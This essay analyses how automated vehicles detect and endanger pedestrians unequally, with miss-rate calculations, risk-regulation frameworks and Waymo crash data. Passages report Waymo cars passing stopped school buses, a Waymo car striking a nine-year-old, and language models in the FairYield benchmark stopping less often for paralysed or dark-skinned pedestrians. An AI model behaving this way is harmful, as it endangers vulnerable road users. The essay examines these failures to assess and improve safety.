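The best-known story about automated vehicles and wheelchair users comes from Jutta Treviranus, director of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, described a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backwards in his wheelchair with his feet, faster than most people walk. At intersections, a well-meaning stranger may grab his chair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus thought machines were unlikely to understand him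 any better than such strangers do, but the article reports no test of this.

*Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better*, a blog post of 30 October 2018 quoted by Whittaker and colleagues, describes a test of several models for guiding automated vehicles. Treviranus showed the models a recording of a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair, and "they all chose to run her over". Treviranus was told that the models were immature and could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. Treviranus later tested improved models, which did the same with greater confidence. Treviranus presumed that these models had learned how wheelchairs usually move and so predicted that this one would go the other way.

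The quoted passage is an anecdote about software responding to a recording, with no vehicle on a road. It does not identify the models or their developers or give the number of trials, and the software is now at least eight years old.

Later retellings made it sound more general. Moura calls it anecdotal evidence but writes that the system failed to recognise the woman as a person, which in the original was only the explanation for the first test. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes Moura in support of a statement about self-driving cars as a whole, that they "do not always see disabled people as people". Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues (2026), in *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility*, write that studies have revealed that automated vehicles often struggle to recognise wheelchair users. They cite only Whittaker and colleagues, who had this anecdote and a prediction that detectors would fail to recognise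 people missing from their training data. (The experiment that Ibrahimi and colleagues ran themselves tracked the eye movements of 1,272 people and did not test any detector.)

Treviranus's explanation is still plausible, and it describes a problem that more data could make worse. A model trained on thousands of wheelchairs rolling forwards is likely to predict that the next one will too. But a vehicle can also track a person's movement. If someone moves backwards at 1.5 metres per second, software that relies more on observed movement than on appearance should detect their direction within a second.

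To observe movement, the software has to recognise the same person from one image to the next. Liu and colleagues tested three tracking programs. In one clip with 35 labelled tracks, the programs produced between 407 and 1,543 tracks because they kept treating the same person as somebody new. However, tracking scores in that clip were higher for wheelchair users than for pedestrians without aids, so the problem was not specific to wheelchair users. The researchers did not test whether software could predict where people would go next.

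Moving backwards is an extreme case, but people with disabilities also depart from typical pedestrian behaviour in more ordinary ways. Zhang and colleagues mention that blind pedestrians may need longer at a crossing to explore it by touch. Moura notes that damaged pavements, missing kerb ramps and uncleared snow often force wheelchair users into the road. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Moura measured how well an automated vehicle predicts such behaviour.

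### Systems in use

Little is public about how well companies' own detectors recognize people with mobility aids. In one reported incident, a delivery robot waiting to cross at the University of Pittsburgh blocked a kerb ramp, and a doctoral student in a wheelchair had to wait in the road among moving traffic. Starship Technologies paused the service in October 2019, within days of starting it, as Zhang and colleagues recount. The robots routinely waited on the ramps, so the cause may have been where they were programmed to stop rather than a failure to detect the student.

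The lack of evidence matters because wheelchair users already die in crashes with human drivers at a higher rate than other pedestrians. PMMA is public, so researchers could start by running ordinary person detectors on its images without further training and counting every well-placed box as a hit, whatever its category. The resulting miss rates could be compared with those for children and adults, but would only cover people seen from the top of a pole.

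## When does a missed detection become an injury?

A missed detection leads to an injury only if the person is in the vehicle's path, the software keeps missing them long enough to delay braking, and the vehicle then hits them hard enough to hurt them. Most misses have no consequences. If a detector misses a woman on the pavement, the car usually drives past her as it would have anyway.

### Group risk as a product

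Multiplying the steps from encounter to injury gives a group's risk in one kind of driving situation, such as stepping out between parked cars on a residential street. There are four factors:

- Exposure (E): how many times a year a member of the group is in this situation and the vehicle must brake or steer to avoid them.
- Late detection (L): the chance that the vehicle detects the person late or not at all.
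- Collision (C): the chance that a late detection ends in a collision.
- Harm (H): the expected harm from that collision, which depends on the impact speed and on the person's body.

Adding up the products for all situations gives the group risk from missed detections:

group risk = Σ (E × L × C × H)

The detector's miss rate affects only L. To see how much the other factors can matter, suppose that for both children and adults, a vehicle detects the person late in one of every 100,000 encounters, and one collision in five causes a serious injury. Each child has 40 encounters a year and each adult has 10. A late detection leads to a collision half the time for children, who tend to run out close to the car, and a fifth of the time for adults. With these invented numbers, the yearly risk of serious injury is 40 in a million for a child and 4 in a million for an adult.

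Unequal miss rates can be harmless. If a detector misses children at 80 metres five times as often as adults, but detects everyone by 60 metres, a car that needs 50 metres to stop will stop in time for both.

An overall miss rate may understate the danger if misses are concentrated in situations where collisions are most likely. The miss rates from Li and colleagues cover only people who are mostly visible, so they exclude cases such as a child half hidden by a parked car, where a miss is most dangerous.

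### From one frame to a sequence

A car's camera may take 30 images, or frames, a second, so a miss in a single frame is very brief, and the software that processes the detections can ignore it. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) allow the detector to miss a person in at most one frame in five as the car approaches a pedestrian crossing.

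Cascade R-CNN missed 5.12% of adults and 26.57% of children in single images. Suppose that misses in successive frames are independent, like throws of a die. A sequence of five frames then meets the rule if it contains no misses or exactly one. For a miss rate p:

chance of breaking the rule = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

The result is 2.4% for adults and 40.0% for children, so a fivefold difference in miss rates becomes a seventeenfold difference in broken sequences. The difference grows because breaking the rule takes two misses, and the chance of missing someone in two particular frames is the square of the miss rate. At night, Cascade R-CNN missed 6.81% of adults and 33.80% of children, and the same calculation gives 4.0% and 55%.

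A detector can break the rule without the vehicle coming close to hitting anyone. If it misses a child in two frames out of five, it still finds the child in the other three. A long run of misses is more dangerous. Suppose the detector misses a child in 26.57% of frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing a child in ten consecutive frames, or a third of a second, is 0.2657¹⁰, about two in a million. If misses are fully correlated, the detector misses a given child either in every frame or in none, and the chance is 26.57%.

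A detector that misses each child in about a quarter of frames has the same miss rate as one that misses about a quarter of children in every frame where they appear, so tests on single images cannot distinguish between the two.

Real misses lie somewhere in between. Successive frames show the same child in the same coat against nearly the same background. A car 50 metres away and travelling at 60 km/h gets only 5.6 metres closer in ten frames, and the child's image becomes about an eighth taller. A child who was too small for the detector in the first frame is probably still too small in the tenth. But small changes in pose or lighting can push a borderline confidence score above the minimum, and the child's image keeps growing as the car approaches. The detector will therefore detect most of the children it misses at first before the car reaches them.

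The table compares the two extremes with an invented case in between. In that case, the detector misses "hard" pedestrians in 90% of frames and everyone else in 2%, and the misses are otherwise independent. To match Cascade R-CNN's miss rates, 28% of children and 3.5% of adults would have to be hard.

| Misses in successive frames | Rule broken: adults | Rule broken: children | Ten misses in a row: adults | Ten misses in a row: children |
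|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.4% | 40.0% | 1 in 8 trillion | 2 in a million |
| Partly correlated | 3.9% | 28.2% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Fully correlated | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.1% | 26.6% |

Correlation makes the detector break the rule less often for children, but the sequences that do break it are much worse. Assuming independence also exaggerates the gap between children and adults in long runs of misses. Under independence, ten misses in a row are about 14 million times as likely for a child as for an adult, compared with eight times in the middle case and five times with full correlation. A developer who assumed independence would greatly underestimate the danger to both groups.

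To measure how correlated the misses are, researchers would need video in which annotators had tracked each child from frame to frame. They could then count the runs of consecutive misses at each distance from the car.

### Tracking, lidar and radar

Once tracking software is following a person, it can continue through a few frames in which the detector misses them. But it needs detections to start a track, often several in quick succession, so it cannot help with a child whom the detector has missed from the start. Tracking therefore compensates much better for scattered misses than for correlated ones.

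Other sensors can help with correlated misses. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. Radar uses radio waves, works better in fog and measures speed directly. Neither depends on visible contrast, such as that between a dark coat and a dark wall, so each should detect some of the people a camera misses.

How much a second sensor helps each group depends on how often that sensor misses people in the group. Suppose that lidar misses 10% of people of any age, independently of the camera, and that the vehicle reacts if either sensor detects someone. With lidar and Cascade R-CNN together, the vehicle would miss 2.7% of children and 0.5% of adults. The gap would shrink from 21 percentage points to 2, although the vehicle would still miss children five times as often as adults. Lidar may also miss children more often, because a small body reflects fewer laser pulses. If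 it missed 20% of children and 10% of adults, the combined rates would be 5.3% and 0.5%. The vehicle would then miss children about ten times as often as adults, but still far less often than with the camera alone.

The vehicle might instead brake only when both sensors detect a person, to avoid braking for shadows. If the lidar misses 10% of each group, the vehicle would then miss 34% of children and 15% of adults, more than with the camera alone. Sensors also share some causes of failure. A parked van blocks light, laser pulses and most radio waves, so adding sensors to the same car roof does little to help detect a child behind the van.

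### Braking and impact speed

The effect of a run of misses depends on how far away the car is. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that a car on a damp road can comfortably slow down by 20 km/h every second. At that rate, a car going 60 km/h stops in three seconds and travels 25 metres. They put the stopping distance at around 50 metres, which leaves 25 metres to spare.

Ten missed frames use up 5.6 metres. If the run of misses starts 50 metres from the person, the car can still stop with 19 metres to spare. If it starts 25 metres away, the car is 5.6 metres short of the distance it needs, and reaches the person at:

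60 km/h × √(5.6 / 25) = 28 km/h

The impact speed is high because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. Emergency braking could still prevent the collision, because a car can stop from 60 km/h in about 17 metres on a dry road and this one would have 19 metres left. The same ten misses could therefore lead to a serious injury, a sudden stop or no effect.

Injuries become more severe as impact speed rises, partly because the energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed. Severity also depends on who is hit. An older person's bones break more easily, and the front of a tall vehicle that would strike an adult's legs or hips can strike a small child's head or chest. So a group that detectors find easily may still face a high risk.

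### Harm after detection

A vehicle can also injure someone whom it detected in good time. It may wrongly predict where they will go, decide not to give way, or lack the room to stop. The full formula for group risk therefore needs a second part:

group risk = Σ E × [L × C × H + (1 − L) × C′ × H′]

C′ is the chance of a collision when detection is on time, and H′ is the expected harm from such a collision. Even if a developer made late detection equally rare for every group, C′ and H′ could still differ between groups.

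Some researchers want to let general-purpose AI models make driving decisions, hoping the models' "common sense" will help in unfamiliar situations. In September 2026, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* introduced FairYield, a benchmark that tests whether such models yield to some pedestrians less often than to others. Human drivers in the United States do this. In an experiment the paper cites (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015), Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross than White pedestrians. Long waits can make people impatient enough to take risks.

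The first FairYield test, "All Else Being Equal", uses text descriptions of street scenes. The researchers selected images in which a pedestrian was about to cross, had a model describe each one, and removed any mention of gender. They then added a personal characteristic of the pedestrian, such as being elderly, Black or blind, to each of the 3,157 descriptions and asked language models whether the car should stop. Because the rest of the description stayed the same, any difference in the answers came from the added words.

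Qwen-3, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, stopped for a pedestrian described as paralysed in only 10% of scenes, compared with a median of about 70% across all descriptions. It stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female and 92% of those whose gender the text left unclear. The other three models nearly always stopped. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of people in every other disability category. Most of the differences for GPT-4o, the only large model in the test, were not statistically significant.

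The 10% may be partly a result of odd wording, if Qwen-3 inferred that a paralysed person could not be about to walk across the road. But that would not explain why the model also stopped less often for pedestrians described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD.

The second test, "Self-Consistency", is for models that accept images. Photographs of two people differ in many ways, so the researchers could not change one characteristic at a time. Instead, they asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car needed to stop for them to cross safely. If the model answered yes, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's age, ethnicity and other characteristics were. They then compared how often the model answered that the car should stop for each group, using the model's own classifications of the pedestrians.

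Qwen-2.5-VL output a stop decision for 7% of people it classified as having fair skin and for none it classified as having very dark skin. SPHINX differed in the other direction, with stop decisions for 20% of people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as White. The researchers acknowledge that this test is weaker than the first because the scenes may differ between groups.

Neither test comes close to driving, because the models only answered yes or no to a few sentences or a still image and had no moving car to control. Apart from GPT-4o, they were also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The median stopping rate for the image models was between 1% and 30%, even in scenes where they had just said that the car needed to stop. No developer could put such a model in charge of a car, whatever its biases. Still, the text results point to a possible problem for systems in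 which one model describes the scene and another decides what to do. The model that wrote the descriptions for FairYield mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times unprompted, so personal characteristics could reach the deciding model by accident.

Cars already on the road provide a clearer example of dangerous behaviour after detection. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past them. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The initial slowing suggests that the cars had detected something they needed to respond to. Waymo said that it had finished installing a software fix in November 2025, but most of the violations happened after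 that. Driving past stopped school buses puts schoolchildren in particular at risk, but a detector's miss rate for children would not reveal this behaviour.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the events from video. The girl got out of a car in a queue, went round its front and crossed the road quickly, passing behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

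Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. The car then braked hard and was travelling at less than 6 mph when it hit her. Using a peer-reviewed model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. At that speed, the car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy.

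If the car did detect her at once, its reaction was probably faster than a person's. But Waymo's comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school while parents were dropping off their children. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped before reaching her if it had braked equally hard from the same point. Equally hard braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, which here was at least 17² − 6² = 253, and 15² is only 225.

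The speed limit where the collision happened was 25 mph, so the car was well below it, but about 12 metres back along the street the limit was 15 mph. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened its investigation on 28 January, and one of the main questions is whether the car was cautious enough. The regulator estimated that 3,067 vehicles used the same driving system. It is examining how the system should behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether the system keeps to speed limits, and how Waymo responded after the impact. It also asked Waymo how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits.

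Neither federal investigation has a published outcome yet. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March, and Claims Journal mentioned NHTSA's investigation on 9 November without reporting a result.

If Waymo's account is correct, the SUV hid the child until the car was too close to stop from 17 mph, so equal miss rates for children and adults would not have prevented the collision. A lower speed probably would have. We can't tell from this case how often Waymo's cars miss children or whether they endanger children more than adults. That would require the number of collisions and the number of encounters for each group.

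## Can an acceptable average hide an unacceptable risk to one group?

An average can hide a high risk to a small group because the group has little influence on it. Aggregate risk per person is the sum of the group risks, each multiplied by the group's share of the people exposed:

aggregate risk = Σ (share × group risk)

Suppose children are 3% of the people exposed and start with the same risk as adults. If the children's risk rises tenfold, the average risk rises by only 27%.

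### What an average miss rate allows

Miss rates combine in the same way. Children were 2.94% of the pedestrians whom Li and colleagues labelled by age, so Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate was:

0.0294 × 26.57% + 0.9706 × 5.12% = 5.75%

If a regulator allowed an overall miss rate of 6%, this detector would pass. It would still pass if it missed 35% of the children. With a limit of 8%, it could miss every child. (Both limits are invented for illustration.)

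A one-point change in the miss rate for adults affects the average as much as a 33-point change in the miss rate for children. Suppose a software update lowers the miss rate for adults by one point, to 4.12%, and raises it for children by 30 points, to 56.57%. The overall miss rate falls from 5.75% to 5.66%, so a developer who tracked only that number would think the detector had improved.

An average can hide a higher miss rate in a smaller group. Suppose 1% of pedestrians use a wheelchair. A detector that missed all of them and 5% of everyone else would have an overall miss rate of 5.95% and would meet the 6% limit.

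The result also depends on which photographs the developer uses. Children were 4.9% of the age-labelled pedestrians in CityPersons but only 1.6% in the night images from EuroCity Persons. If Cascade R-CNN missed 26.57% of children and 5.12% of adults everywhere, its overall miss rate would be 6.2% with the first mix and 5.5% with the second. It would exceed the limit with the first mix and meet it with the second, even though its miss rate for each group was the same. Outside a school where half the pedestrians were children, its overall miss rate would be 15.8%.

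A separate limit of 10% on the miss rate for children would protect them more efficiently than a tighter overall limit. To guarantee that the detector missed no more than 10% of children, however well it did on adults, the overall limit would have to be 0.29%, about a twentieth of Cascade R-CNN's actual miss rate.

### Limits on individual risk

Some regulators limit the risk to each person, which prevents a low average from excusing a very high risk to a few people. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a document from 2001 that HSE's inspectors still use, combines such limits with a comparison of costs and benefits. It sets these guidelines for a person's yearly risk of death:

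| Yearly risk of death | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for most workers |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable for both |

Above the upper limits, HSE would normally rule out an activity whatever its benefits. Between the upper limits and one in a million, people may tolerate the risk in return for benefits, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable. Below one in a million, HSE doesn't usually ask for further precautions, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable ones remains. HSE describes the figures as guidelines to apply with common sense.

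HSE usually assesses the risk to a "hypothetical person" with a defined pattern of exposure, such as the person most exposed to the hazard. For a nuclear site, this might be a child who is always in the nearest home. Each exposed population usually needs its own hypothetical person, and HSE may add separate assessments for particularly vulnerable groups. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors, also directs them to the hypothetical people at greatest risk.

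For a robotaxi service, one hypothetical person could be a child who crosses in front of an automated car twice a day on 190 school days, or 380 times a year. To keep this child's yearly risk of death below one in a million, the chance of death per crossing would have to be below 1 in 380 million. For an adult who crosses 38 times a year, it would have to be below 1 in 38 million. The car would have to be ten times safer per crossing for the child, whom its detector may be more likely to miss.

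The choice of hypothetical person matters. HSE acknowledges the criticism that limits of this kind can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend too much on preventing them. An assessment based on a child who runs out from behind a van 380 times a year would have this problem, while one based on a child who always waits at the kerb would underestimate the risk and lead regulators to spend too little.

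HSE's numerical limits are the same for a child and an adult, but its decisions also take vulnerability into account, because a hazard with a low average risk can unfairly affect vulnerable groups such as the young or the elderly. In the late 1990s, for example, the average yearly risk of death from gas across the population of Great Britain was 1 in 1.51 million. That is low enough to be broadly acceptable, but some landlords were endangering their tenants, many of them young, by avoiding the cost of simple safety checks. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, and wrote that such concerns in effect override the average.

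HSE also applies different criteria to proposed schools, hospitals and old people's homes near chemical plants than to ordinary housing. But it says there is no generally agreed way to weigh the death of a child against that of an elderly person.

### Limits per mile or per fleet

Vehicle crash statistics usually count events per mile, so they are a poor measure of any one person's risk. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year in a city of two million people and kills one person per 100 million miles, or two people a year. If everyone in the city is equally exposed, each person's yearly risk is 1 in a million. But if both deaths each year occur among 10,000 children who walk to school along the busiest routes, each child's yearly risk is 1 in 5,000. That is twice HSE's upper limit for the public, although the death rate per mile is the same.

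A limit on deaths per mile also doesn't restrict how much the fleet drives. If the fleet drives three times as far in the same city without becoming safer, residents' risk roughly triples while the rate per mile stays constant. A limit on the fleet's total deaths would account for the increase, but not for how the deaths are distributed across groups.

Limits on individual risk need a limit on total risk as well. If 300 million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, about 300 will die each year. HSE accepts that a low risk to each person can still add up to a total that society would reject.

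### Positive risk balance

Much of the debate about automated driving instead uses a relative criterion called positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving. The criterion comes from the 2017 report of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Under the commission's second rule, the state may license automated systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Its third rule allows risks that technology cannot avoid, as long as the overall balance is positive.

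The commission considered more than total harm. Its second rule also puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, and under its fifth, vehicles should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. On programming cars for unavoidable accidents, it said that minimising the number of victims could be justified if this "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which it considered in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few people. The commission did not explicitly apply this condition of equal risk reduction to licensing, so a vehicle could meet the second rule's test of overall harm while making some people less safe.

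In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. Total harm can fall while risk shifts to an identifiable group, which they think is especially unlikely to be accepted if the group is vulnerable. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who imagined a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thought this vehicle might be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall.

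Koopman and Widen admit that the school-bus case is extreme, but risk can shift in less obvious ways. The table gives invented yearly figures for a city with 1.6 million adults and 400,000 children, where either of two automated fleets could replace human drivers.

| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults killed | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| Children killed | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Total killed | 88 | 48 | 54 |
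| Deaths per million adults | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Deaths per million children | 20 | 40 | 15 |

Fleet A reduces total deaths by 45% but doubles the number of children killed. This could happen if its cars avoided crashes caused by speeding and drunk driving but reacted badly to children who ran into the road. Fleet B reduces total deaths by 39% and makes both groups safer.

Both fleets have a positive risk balance, and Fleet A has the better one. Both also fall below HSE's upper limit for the public of 100 deaths per million people, because even Fleet A's risk to children averages only 40 per million. To identify the problem with Fleet A, a safety case would have to compare each group's risk with that group's risk under human drivers.

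*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by an expert group that advised the European Commission, comes close to requiring this comparison. Its top ethical requirement is that these vehicles do not increase the risk to road users compared with manual driving. It also calls for better safety for all road users, including children, cyclists and elderly people, and warns that injury and death rates per million kilometres can mislead. Koopman and Widen summarise the report's first recommendation as saying that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

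Britain's HSE guidance is more permissive about shifting risk. If a safety measure transfers risk to other people, inspectors subtract the added risk from the measure's benefits. The transfer can therefore be acceptable if the measure still does enough good overall.

The main argument for accepting Fleet A is that six more people would die each year with Fleet B. Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding risk transfers may reduce the safety benefit of automation. They also describe work by Kalra and Groves (2017) that became known for the idea that cars only 10% safer than human drivers should be deployed, because waiting for better ones would mean more deaths. But an operator might not have to choose between the two outcomes. If most of Fleet A's extra child deaths happened near schools, its cars could slow down there or avoid the area at drop-off and pick-up times, and adults would keep most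 of the benefit.

Koopman and Widen base much of their argument on what the public and regulators are likely to accept. That is a separate question from whether shifting risk onto children would be morally wrong even if the public accepted it.

### Which human drivers to compare with

A positive risk balance depends on the human driving used as the baseline. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. The age of the vehicles matters too. A new automated car might appear safer than the average human-driven car only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and it might be safer still with a person driving it.

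Human driving is also more dangerous for some groups than for others. Kraemer and Benton, researchers at Georgetown University, studied deaths between 2006 and 2012 among American pedestrians who used wheelchairs. According to a summary by CMAP, the Chicago region's planning agency, they found that 2.07 per 100,000 wheelchair users died in pedestrian crashes each year, 36% more than the pedestrian death rate for the whole population. The 95% confidence interval was 1.60 to 2.54, or roughly 5% to 67% above the overall rate. These are deaths per person, so if wheelchair users spend less time near traffic than other people, the excess per trip is even larger.

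Drivers failed to yield in 21.4% of the crashes, and in 76.4% the researchers found no sign of an attempt to avoid the collision. An automated car that detected wheelchair users reliably could therefore prevent some of these deaths. It could not fix the roads, however, and 18.3% of the crashes at intersections happened where there was no crosswalk.

One possible baseline is each group's own risk under human drivers. For wheelchair users, that is about 21 deaths per million a year. If automated cars reduced it to 19, wheelchair users would be safer but would still die at a rate about 25% above the general pedestrian rate of roughly 15 per million. This baseline prevents new harm to a group but lets most of an existing inequality continue.

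Another baseline is the average human-driven risk for the whole population. This would require a larger improvement for wheelchair users, but it could allow risk to rise for a group that is now safer than average. In the invented city, human drivers killed 44 people per million overall and 20 children per million. Fleet A, with 40 child deaths per million, would pass this test despite doubling the risk to children.

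A safety case could use whichever baseline is lower for each group. This would reject Fleet A and also require automated cars to bring wheelchair users' risk down to the general rate. That standard is demanding because some of the excess risk comes from roads and pavements that the developer does not control. Similarly, the European expert group's fifth recommendation, as Koopman and Widen summarise it, suggests that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour to redress existing inequalities in risk.

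HSE's upper limit on individual risk to the public would be a poor substitute for a human baseline on the road, because it is nearly five times the death rate that Kraemer and Benton found for wheelchair users. Automated vehicles could quadruple that rate and still stay below the limit.

Human driving can also be unfair in ways that don't appear in death rates. If a developer judged how an automated car yields to each group against how human drivers yield to that same group, the car could pass even if it made Black pedestrians wait 32% longer than White pedestrians, as drivers did in the American crossing experiment. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* argues that developers should test for such bias before deployment. The crossing experiment measured waiting, however, so it doesn't provide a human baseline for injuries to Black pedestrians.

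### Waymo's crash record

The largest published comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In September, Waymo reported that its cars had been in 841 (82%) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been in over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The table shows injury crashes for several of the crash types Waymo reports.

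| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo calculated the expected numbers from police-reported crashes in the areas where it operates. It left out freeways, gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It counted its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. The benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car would be. But even if the expected number of pedestrian crashes were half Waymo's estimate, seven crashes would still be a reduction of about 85%.

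The overall figure hides large differences between cities. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin results are compatible because they cover different periods and count different crashes.

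Waymo breaks down its results by city, severity and type of crash, but not by the age, race or disability of the people hurt. It says that public data on human crashes and mileage limit how finely it can break down its comparison with human drivers, and that smaller categories reduce statistical power. It also reports crashes per vehicle mile rather than injuries per person, partly because the federal crash reports give only the most severe injury in each crash.

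Even so, the total limits how bad the result for any one group could be. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes, so no group can have been involved in more than seven. Suppose human drivers would have had 93 such crashes, and a quarter of them, about 23, would have injured children. Even if all seven of Waymo's crashes injured children, that would be 70% fewer than with human drivers.

Crashes involving a much smaller group could have increased even though the total fell. If wheelchair users would have been hurt in 2% of the 93 crashes expected with human drivers, their expected number would be about 1.9. Three such crashes among Waymo's seven would be an increase of about 60%, while the total for all pedestrians would still be 93% lower. In general, a group's number can have risen only if the group accounts for less than 7.5% of the expected crashes (seven actual crashes divided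 by 93 expected). Nothing suggests that this has happened, and with such small numbers an increase could easily be due to chance.

A separate comparison for children would need its own human baseline. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, an analysis of American crash data, estimates that police-reported data miss about 16% of nonfatal injuries to child pedestrians. Waymo assumes twice that share for injury crashes in general. If 16% is right, applying Waymo's adjustment for underreporting to children would make human drivers look about 24% more dangerous to them than they are.

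Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Koopman and Widen give the American average as one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about four deaths over the same distance, too few to break down by group.

Waymo already publishes a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers. For the seven pedestrian crashes, it could add each injured pedestrian's age group and whether they used a mobility aid. Readers could then see whether the injuries were concentrated in one group, even without a matching human baseline.

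## When is an unequal share of risk wrong?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether an unequal share of harm is wrong, and knowing exactly who gets hurt would not settle the question. A third fleet in the invented city of 1.6 million adults and 400,000 children illustrates where they disagree. Fleet C kills 12 more people a year than Fleet A but gives everyone the same risk.

| | Deaths per million adults | Deaths per million children | Total deaths |
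|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50 | 20 | 88 |
| Fleet A | 20 | 40 | 48 |
| Fleet B | 30 | 15 | 54 |
| Fleet C | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Choosing Fleet C over Fleet A would save four children a year at the cost of 16 adults.

### The smallest total

The simplest rule is to minimise total expected harm, and it favours Fleet A. It gives every death the same weight, whoever dies.

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who wrote the entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case in which this rule seems unfair. One option exposes a single person to a 90% chance of death, and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for the first option and 1 for the second, so the rule requires choosing the first, which puts all the risk on one person.

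The economist John Harsanyi defended such totals by imagining a person who chooses a society without knowing who they will be in it, but knowing what share of the population is in each position. In the invented city, that person would face a risk of 24 in a million with Fleet A and 30 in a million with Fleet C, so they would choose Fleet A for their own sake. The defence is a good one when nobody knows who they are, but real parents know that they have children, and a developer who has tested its detector by age knows which group it is putting at greater risk.

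The rule also requires a unit of harm. If harm is measured in years of life lost, with 70 for a child's death and 40 for an adult's, the annual harm is 2,400 years for Fleet A, 2,340 for Fleet B and 2,760 for Fleet C. By this measure, Fleet B is better than Fleet A, although it kills six more people.

### Rights and fair exchange

Another approach starts from each person's right not to be harmed. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether imposing even a slight probability of harm violates that right. If it does, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. Otherwise, the right must stop applying below some probability, and Nozick saw that such a threshold is hard to defend, since people who believe in property rights don't usually make an exception for stealing a penny.

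Hansson suggests that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, one that holds unless something overrides it. He thinks one thing that can override it is a fair exchange. For example, I may endanger you by driving if you may endanger me in the same way. More generally, Hansson would let people impose a risk on someone if society shares out such risks fairly and the arrangement is to that person's advantage.

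Fleet A is a poor exchange for children, who face more risk so that adults can face less. Fleet C gives both groups equal shares but also raises children's risk, so equal shares can still be a poor exchange. Only Fleet B benefits both groups, and it does so with unequal shares, so a fair exchange doesn't require equal ones.

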